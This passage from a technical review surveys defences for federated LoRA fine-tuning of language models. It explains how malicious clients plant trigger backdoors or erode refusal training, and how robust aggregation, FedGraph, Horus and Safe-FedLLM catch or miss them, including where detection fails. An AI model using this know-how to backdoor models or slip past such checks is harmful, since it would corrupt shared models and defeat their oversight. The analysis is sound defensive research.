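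Full encryption need not take 18 GB. The reported sizes imply that each column of 16 numbers gets its own encrypted block of about 0.22 MB, but a block with these settings can hold 4,096 numbers. If the server only had to add, clients could fill the blocks, and the whole rank-16 adapter would take an estimated 150 MB, or 75 MB if clients trained only B. That would hide every number the clients send, but use three to six times as much traffic as encrypting four columns. Filling the blocks may also explain why Bossy and colleagues, who used the same encryption scheme, found the overhead minimal.

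All clients in SHE-LoRA share one private key, so a single client that cooperates with the server can expose everyone's encrypted columns. Liu, Yan and colleagues suggest, but have not built, schemes in which several clients must decrypt together. These schemes have higher overhead.

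## Telling malicious clients from unusual ones

Masks and encryption hide clients' updates from the server, which also keeps it from noticing sabotage. A malicious client may want to make the shared model worse in general, plant a backdoor that makes the model misbehave whenever a prompt contains a secret trigger, or undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

Plain averaging offers no protection against malicious clients. If nine clients send 1 and a tenth sends −1,000, the average is about −99, and the tenth client could have produced any other average by choosing a different number. A server can easily reject a number as extreme as −1,000, but an update of ordinary size that points in an unusual direction is much harder to judge, because a clinic with unusual patients sends such updates too.

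### Rules that resist outliers

The usual remedy is a robust aggregation rule, which replaces the average and limits how far a few clients can move the result. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, collected the main rules in an open-source library:

- The median takes the middle value of each number across the clients.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest few values of each number and averages the rest.
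- Krum scores each client by how far its update lies from its nearest neighbours, then uses the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates.
- Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with the average of itself and the updates closest to it, then applies one of the other rules.

Suppose nine clients each send one number. Seven send +1 and two send −1.

| Rule | Result |
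|---|---|
| Mean | 0.56 |
| Median | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, without the two highest and two lowest | 1 |
| Krum | 1 |
| Mixing each update with its six nearest, then the mean | 0.87 |
| Mixing each update with its six nearest, then the median | 1 |

The server receives the same nine numbers whether the two clients are malicious or honest with different needs. If they are malicious, the average over the honest clients is 1, and the median is correct. If they are honest, as when two clinics want the opposite change to the shared model, the correct average is 0.56, and the median ignores them.

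González and colleagues warn that robust rules can discard honest updates as outliers when clients' data differ a lot. Mixing is meant to reduce this problem by bringing the updates closer together before aggregation. In the example, it moves the two unusual updates from −1 to 0.43, but the median still discards them.

Robust rules can also go wrong when every honest client is ordinary. In an example from the library, three honest clients send 1, 4 and 7, and a malicious client sends −4. The honest average is 4 and the plain mean is 2. The trimmed mean drops both the −4 and the honest 7 and returns 2.5, which is hardly better than the plain mean.

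An aggregation rule that withstands one attack may fail against another. In a test with ten honest and two malicious clients and very uneven data, the trimmed mean performed well against one of three attacks and badly against the other two. González and colleagues therefore score each rule by its worst result over a set of attacks, some of which adjust their strength to do the most damage to the rule in use.

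### A limit that no rule can beat

In the nine-client example, the correct answer is either 0.56 or 1. These are 0.44 apart, so any number the server chooses will be wrong by at least 0.22 in one of the two cases.

The same argument works in general. Suppose a share δ of the clients send updates that lie a distance D from everyone else's. If these clients are honest, the correct average lies δD away from the majority's update. If they are malicious, the majority's update is itself correct. A server that cannot tell the cases apart must be wrong by at least δD/2 in one of them. When all the clients are honest, their mean squared distance from their own average is ζ² = δ(1−δ)D². Substituting this gives

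squared error ≥ δζ² / (4(1 − δ)).

The smallest possible error grows with δ, the share of clients that might be malicious, and with ζ, the typical distance between an honest client and the honest average. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved in 2022 that federated training in general has a limit of this form, proportional to δζ², which neither more rounds nor a better aggregation rule can remove. By this formula, the error is at least 17% of ζ if one client in ten may be malicious, and at least 41% if four in ten may be.

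The limit disappears when all honest clients send the same update, so tests on evenly split data overstate how well defences work. Private adapters may lower the limit if they absorb some of the differences between clients. The limit also depends on the server knowing nothing beyond the updates. A server that has examples of harmful behaviour, or can test the model itself, may be able to distinguish cases that it could not tell apart from the updates alone.

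### When honest and malicious adapters both drift

A malicious client's LoRA updates can resemble those of honest clients with unusual data. In *Lorica*, Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers with 15 clients that had uneven data and shared only their B matrices. One client used deliberately wrong labels. When the team reduced the updates to three dimensions and plotted them, some honest clients had drifted away from the rest, and the malicious client overlapped with some of these. The updates may still be separable in thousands of dimensions, but a rule that dropped every outlier would have dropped honest clients too.

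Dropping every client that had deviated nevertheless gave more accurate models than keeping them all. Qi and colleagues point out that the dropped clients may hold knowledge the others lack. Wrong labels also don't prove malice, since a clinic with careless record-keeping could send much the same update. The server might be right to limit that clinic's influence even though the clinic isn't malicious.

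In Lorica, the server groups clients with similar updates, takes the median of each group, and drops clients whose updates are unusually far from it. An unusual clinic can remain if a few others resemble it. But attackers can control small groups more easily, because two malicious clients in a group of three determine its median.

Qi and colleagues tested Lorica with 5% to 15% malicious clients, or one or two of the 15. Its models were more accurate and more robust than the team's earlier method combined with the median or trimmed mean. Lorica also trains better than the earlier method when nobody attacks, so the filter does not account for the whole gap. The data were only mildly skewed (Dirichlet parameter 10), and honest and malicious clients are harder to separate when the data are more skewed.

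### Looking for attacks in A

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning*, looked for a part of the adapter that is less affected by differences among honest clients. They found that matrix A stayed stable across clients and rounds, while matrix B fluctuated for both honest and malicious clients. This fits the earlier evidence that A barely changes from its starting values during training.

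The Horus method scores each client from the singular values of its A matrix, which give the sizes of the matrix's rank-1 pieces. It measures how evenly the total is spread across the pieces and how much of it the five largest hold. A client scores high if either measure is far from the round's average. The server drops clients above the 95th percentile and, among the rest, gives more weight to those whose main direction matches the previous round's.

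The tests of Horus used small image models with adapters on two layers and ten clients, two of them malicious. The clients' data was strongly skewed, with a Dirichlet parameter from 0.1 to 0.5. Over three datasets, six attacks and three levels of skew, Horus had the best accuracy in 49 of 54 settings. Its lead was usually small, averaging 2.7 points over the next best rule on CIFAR-10. With wrong labels and the strongest skew on that dataset, Horus reached 44.7%, the next best rule 42.6% and Krum 30.7%. Krum may do badly here because it keeps only one client's update, and no single client has seen all the classes.

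The choice of factor made a bigger difference to accuracy than the lead over other rules. Under one attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 48.4% when scoring on A, 37.6% when scoring on B, and 39.8% when scoring on both. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to fluctuations in B, which make the server exclude honest clients.

The 95th percentile is an odd threshold for ten clients because normally only the highest score lies above it, so the server drops exactly one client in every round. If two clients are malicious, the server keeps at least one of them, and if none are, it drops an honest one. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the dropped client was honest.

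The score also leaves out B, where most of an adapter's learning happens, so it cannot detect a harmful change confined to B. It measures only the sizes of A's components, not their directions. The weighting step is meant to detect reversed updates, but a matrix and its negative have the same singular directions, so it gives both the same weight.

### Clients that agree too closely

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that clients planting the same backdoor send similar updates because they share a goal, while honest clients' updates scatter because their data differ. A rule that flags outliers can therefore mistake honest clients for attackers.

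FedGraph works on relations between clients:

1. The server measures the cosine similarity between every pair of adapter updates and links the pairs that score above 0.8.
2. It describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to everyone else.
3. It groups clients with similar descriptions. A group counts only if it contains more than half the clients, and the server discards everyone outside it.

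The experiments used three language models of about seven billion parameters, rank-32 adapters and ten clients, up to four of them malicious. On one task, the backdoors were meant to make Llama-2-7B give abusive answers. Under plain averaging, five kinds of backdoor worked on 44% to 92% of prompts that contained the trigger, while none worked with FedGraph.

On that task FedGraph caught 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly discarded 2.3% of honest ones. FLAME, an older defence that filters updates by direction, caught 19% and discarded about half the honest updates. (The paper gives 15.9% for FLAME, but its five rows average 19.0%.)

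According to the abstract, FedGraph consistently keeps attack success below 10%, but the detailed results contradict this. One backdoor that unlocks forbidden answers still worked 21% of the time on Llama. In a test of backdoors meant to cause wrong classifications, the attack success rate was 29% to 50%, although the protected models were wrong about as often without the trigger. The models may also have been working poorly. Their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, was 353 with FedGraph and over 100,000 with the other methods. A working model of this size would normally score far below 353.

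Detection was weaker with fewer attackers. When only one client in ten was malicious, FedGraph caught it about a third of the time and wrongly discarded 8% to 14% of honest updates, or roughly one honest client per round. This is because honest clients have no links when their updates are scattered, and a lone attacker has none either, so the attacker's description is identical to theirs.

Chen and colleagues argue that attackers cannot exploit this weakness, because fewer attackers also do less damage. With one attacker, backdoors worked only 10% of the time on average even under plain averaging, although one worked 37% of the time. With three malicious clients using another backdoor, FedGraph caught 17% of the malicious updates, and the backdoor worked on 34% of prompts, slightly more than without any defence.

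The experiments with adaptive attackers covered fewer malicious clients, less poisoned data and larger updates, but not malicious clients that deliberately make their updates less alike.

An honest minority can produce the same warning sign that FedGraph uses to detect attackers. In the nine-client example, the two clients that send −1 agree perfectly with each other and disagree with everyone else. They could be two attackers or two branches of the same clinic. The experiments could not reveal this problem because the honest clients differed only in the length of their texts. Strengthening the length skew (Dirichlet 0.1) lowered the share of malicious updates caught to 85% and doubled the share of honest updates discarded to 5%.

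### Whether LoRA is easier to corrupt than full fine-tuning

In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) present theory and experiments indicating that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning but is more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, in which bad training data lower the model's accuracy.

The theory is about how strongly training on one example changes the model's response to another. In an idealised network with infinitely wide layers, a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel describes this influence. Under full fine-tuning, the influence passes through every direction of a layer's input, but under LoRA it passes through AᵀA, which keeps only as many directions as the rank. A rank-16 adapter on a layer with 4,096 inputs therefore keeps only 16 directions, and the usual random initialisation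 shrinks each to about a third of its strength.

A model that can respond to fewer features of its training data is less able to learn a separate rule for a rare trigger, but it is also less able to learn its real task when many of the training examples are bad. Liang and colleagues find that rank and the size of the starting values in LoRA's A matrix matter most, so a higher rank makes LoRA behave more like full fine-tuning.

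The analysis assumes that LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in only one layer, and the tests used a single trainer without federation. Better resistance also does not guarantee safety, since the backdoors that succeeded on up to 92% of prompts in the FedGraph tests were all planted through LoRA adapters.

### Losing safety training

A minority of clients that fine-tune on harmful material can weaken the shared model's trained refusals of dangerous requests, and standard robust rules do little to prevent it. Two studies measured this with ten clients, three of them malicious, and tried different defences. The table shows how often a simple text-matching rule classified the model's answers to harmful requests as safe when honest clients trained on ordinary chat data.

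| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No malicious clients | 82.9% | 90.8% |
| Three malicious clients, plain averaging | 49.8% | 51.7% |
| Three malicious clients, best existing robust rule | 56.0% | 61.7% |
| Three malicious clients, the study's own defence | 77.3% | 91.9% |

The Llama-2 results come from Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*. They explain that malicious clients that train on harmful answers still teach the model to answer in detail, as honest clients do, so their updates look alike. In a test with six honest and four malicious clients, who used five datasets between them, the updates did not form separate groups by similarity, and Krum gave two of the honest clients no weight.

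This seems to contradict FedGraph, whose malicious clients stood out by resembling one another. But the FedGraph attackers all taught the model the same response to a trigger, while those in the mixed test used two different harmful datasets and shared no trigger.

Ye and colleagues report in their abstract that existing rules improved safety by at most 4 points. Their tables show larger gains on the text-matching measure, up to 15 points with one pair of datasets. But the score for that pair still reached only 45.6%, compared with 79.0% without malicious clients.

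### Repairing the model afterwards

Ye and colleagues' own defence does not try to identify malicious clients. After the last round, the server fine-tunes the combined adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples. Some examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and others pair ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

The 77.3% in the table comes from examples that a separate language model generated, while examples from an existing dataset gave 68.7% and examples from the damaged model gave 62.7%. A second measure, in which a language model judges the answers, fell from 66.2% to 26.0% under attack and rose to 84.2% after the repair. The repaired score is higher than the score without any malicious clients, so the server's examples added caution that the honest clients' data did not contain.

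The repair barely changed scores on the first turn of MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness (4.14 before and 4.23 after). It also raised the safety score from about 40% to about 80% in tests with 50 and 100 clients and the same share of malicious clients. Adding a robust rule raised the final score by at most four points, which suggests that most of the protection came from the repair.

This defence excludes no clients, so it cannot wrongly exclude an honest one, but it can still override an honest client's objective. For example, a clinic that wants direct answers about dosage might find that training on the server's examples has made the shared model refuse to give them, and a general helpfulness test would probably not detect this.

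The server also repairs only the faults it has examples of, so a backdoor that stays inactive without its trigger may survive the repair. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study of deliberately backdoored models, found that such backdoors can survive ordinary safety training.

### A classifier trained to recognise harmful updates

The Llama-3.1 results come from *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), whose server does try to identify malicious clients. Before federated training starts, the researchers simulate honest and malicious clients and train a simple classifier on the changes in the B matrices of the model's first layer. During training, the classifier estimates the probability that each client's update is malicious, and the server reduces that client's weight accordingly. If the average weight in a round is very low, the server skips the round.

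Scoring on B worked for Safe-FedLLM although it failed in the Horus tests. Horus only compares clients with one another, which does not show whether a fluctuation in B is harmful. Safe-FedLLM's classifier was trained on labelled examples of harm, so it can distinguish harmful fluctuations even without an honest majority. With five of ten clients malicious, the safety score was 94.0% with Safe-FedLLM and 45.8% with plain averaging.

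The classifier became less precise as training went on, because the shared model moved away from the one the classifier had learned on. Tao and colleagues tried two remedies. In the simpler versions of the method, the server fixes each client's weight after 20 of the 100 rounds. In the version behind the 91.9%, each client also trains a second "shadow" adapter, which the server inspects but never merges into the model. The client's weight is (1 − ρ)⁷, where ρ is the share of the shadow adapter's training steps that the classifier flags. A client keeps 48% of its weight if a tenth of its steps are flagged, and less than 1% if half are.

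On Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score was 97.9% with the shadow adapter and about 70% with the simpler versions. The shadow adapter doubled the memory needed, from 20.6 to 41.2 GB, but added only five minutes to total training time, which rose to two hours and 40 minutes.

The client trains the shadow adapter itself, and the design gives the server no way to check that the client used the same data for both the shadow and real adapters. The defence therefore relies on some cooperation from the clients it is meant to catch. The simulated attackers trained on harmful data but otherwise followed the protocol.

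Tao and colleagues list other limits. Clients must start from the same random adapter values as the classifier's training runs, and each new base model needs a new classifier. The classifier learned from other examples in the same datasets that the simulated clients used, so the results are weak evidence of how well it detects unfamiliar kinds of harm. It might flag a poison-control centre that trains on honest questions about toxic substances.

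### Honest minorities in the tests

| Defence | Malicious clients | How honest clients differed | Honest updates wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorica | 5% to 15% of 15 | Mild skew in image classes | Not measured |
| Horus | 2 of 10 | Strong skew in image classes, and two model designs | Not measured |
| FedGraph | 1 to 4 of 10 | Text length | 2% with four attackers, 8% to 14% with one |
| Safe-FedLLM | 2 to 5 of 10 | Very little, as all used the same chat dataset | Precision fell as training went on |
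| Repair after training | 3 of 10 | Very little, except in the mixed test | None, since it excludes nobody |

None of these experiments included honest clients that wanted a different answer to the same question, so the clients wrongly excluded in the table had the same goal as the majority but somewhat different data. An honest minority with its own objective would probably fare worse, since the median, Krum and FedGraph all favour the larger group by design.

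There is also little evidence on attackers that adapt. FedGraph's tests covered the options that weaken an attack. Zhang and colleagues tested Horus against an attack designed to fit the server's aggregation rule, but do not say whether they fitted it to Horus's own score.

In a federation of known organisations, the server can reduce a flagged client's weight for a round while people ask the organisation about its data. This is realistic for ten hospitals under contract but hardly possible for thousands of phones.

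### Inspecting updates that clients want to hide

Lorica, Horus, FedGraph, Safe-FedLLM and the robust rules all need each client's update, which secure aggregation hides. In the nine-client example, the server would see only the total, 5, so it could not tell seven clients at +1 and two at −1 from nine clients at about 0.56. Repairing the model afterwards is the only defence described here that works unchanged with secure aggregation, because it needs only the combined adapter.

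One compromise is to mask updates within small groups, so that the server sees one sum per group and takes the median of the group averages. With three groups of three, the result depends on where the two clients that send −1 end up:

| Position of the two clients | Group averages | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | 1, 1, −0.33 | 1 |
| Different groups | 1, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 |

If the two clients are malicious and land in different groups, the median is 0.33, which is further from the honest average of 1 than the plain mean of 0.56. Smaller groups would isolate attackers better but hide each honest client among fewer others.

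Clients can also use cryptographic proofs to show that the length of a masked update is within an agreed limit, without revealing the update. This stops the client that sends −1,000 but doesn't help in the nine-client example, where every update has the same length.

When clients add privacy noise, the server can see their individual updates, but the noise distorts them. Suppose two malicious clients compute identical updates of length 1, and each adds independent noise of length 1 before sending its update. The cosine similarity of their updates falls from 1 to about 0.5, below FedGraph's threshold of 0.8. It stays above 0.8 only if the noise is less than half as long as the update. In a rank-16 adapter for one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, that limits the noise to a standard deviation of about 0.0014 per parameter.

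Enough noise can remove a backdoor by itself, but it may also erase what the model learned from useful training. When Chen and colleagues added noise for ε = 3, none of the five backdoors worked, but the model produced gibberish. FLAME's lighter, adaptive noise left the backdoors working on 47% to 87% of prompts.

Noise also makes malicious clients harder to detect, because the server has to tolerate deviations about as large as the noise in honest updates. Adding more clients averages out the honest noise, but not the effect of a fixed share of malicious clients, who can all push in the same direction.

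Allouah and colleagues proved in 2023 that when clients do not trust the server, any algorithm that protects each client's data with differential privacy and tolerates some malicious clients must trade off privacy, robustness and accuracy.

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) later eased the trade-off by changing the trust assumption. Each pair of clients adds shared noise that largely cancels in the sum, as masks do, but the server still sees individual noisy updates and can apply a robust rule to them. Accuracy approaches what a trusted server could achieve and is much better than when every client adds independent noise. In practice the noise cancels only partially, because when the server drops or shrinks one client's update, the noise that client shared with the others stays in the result.
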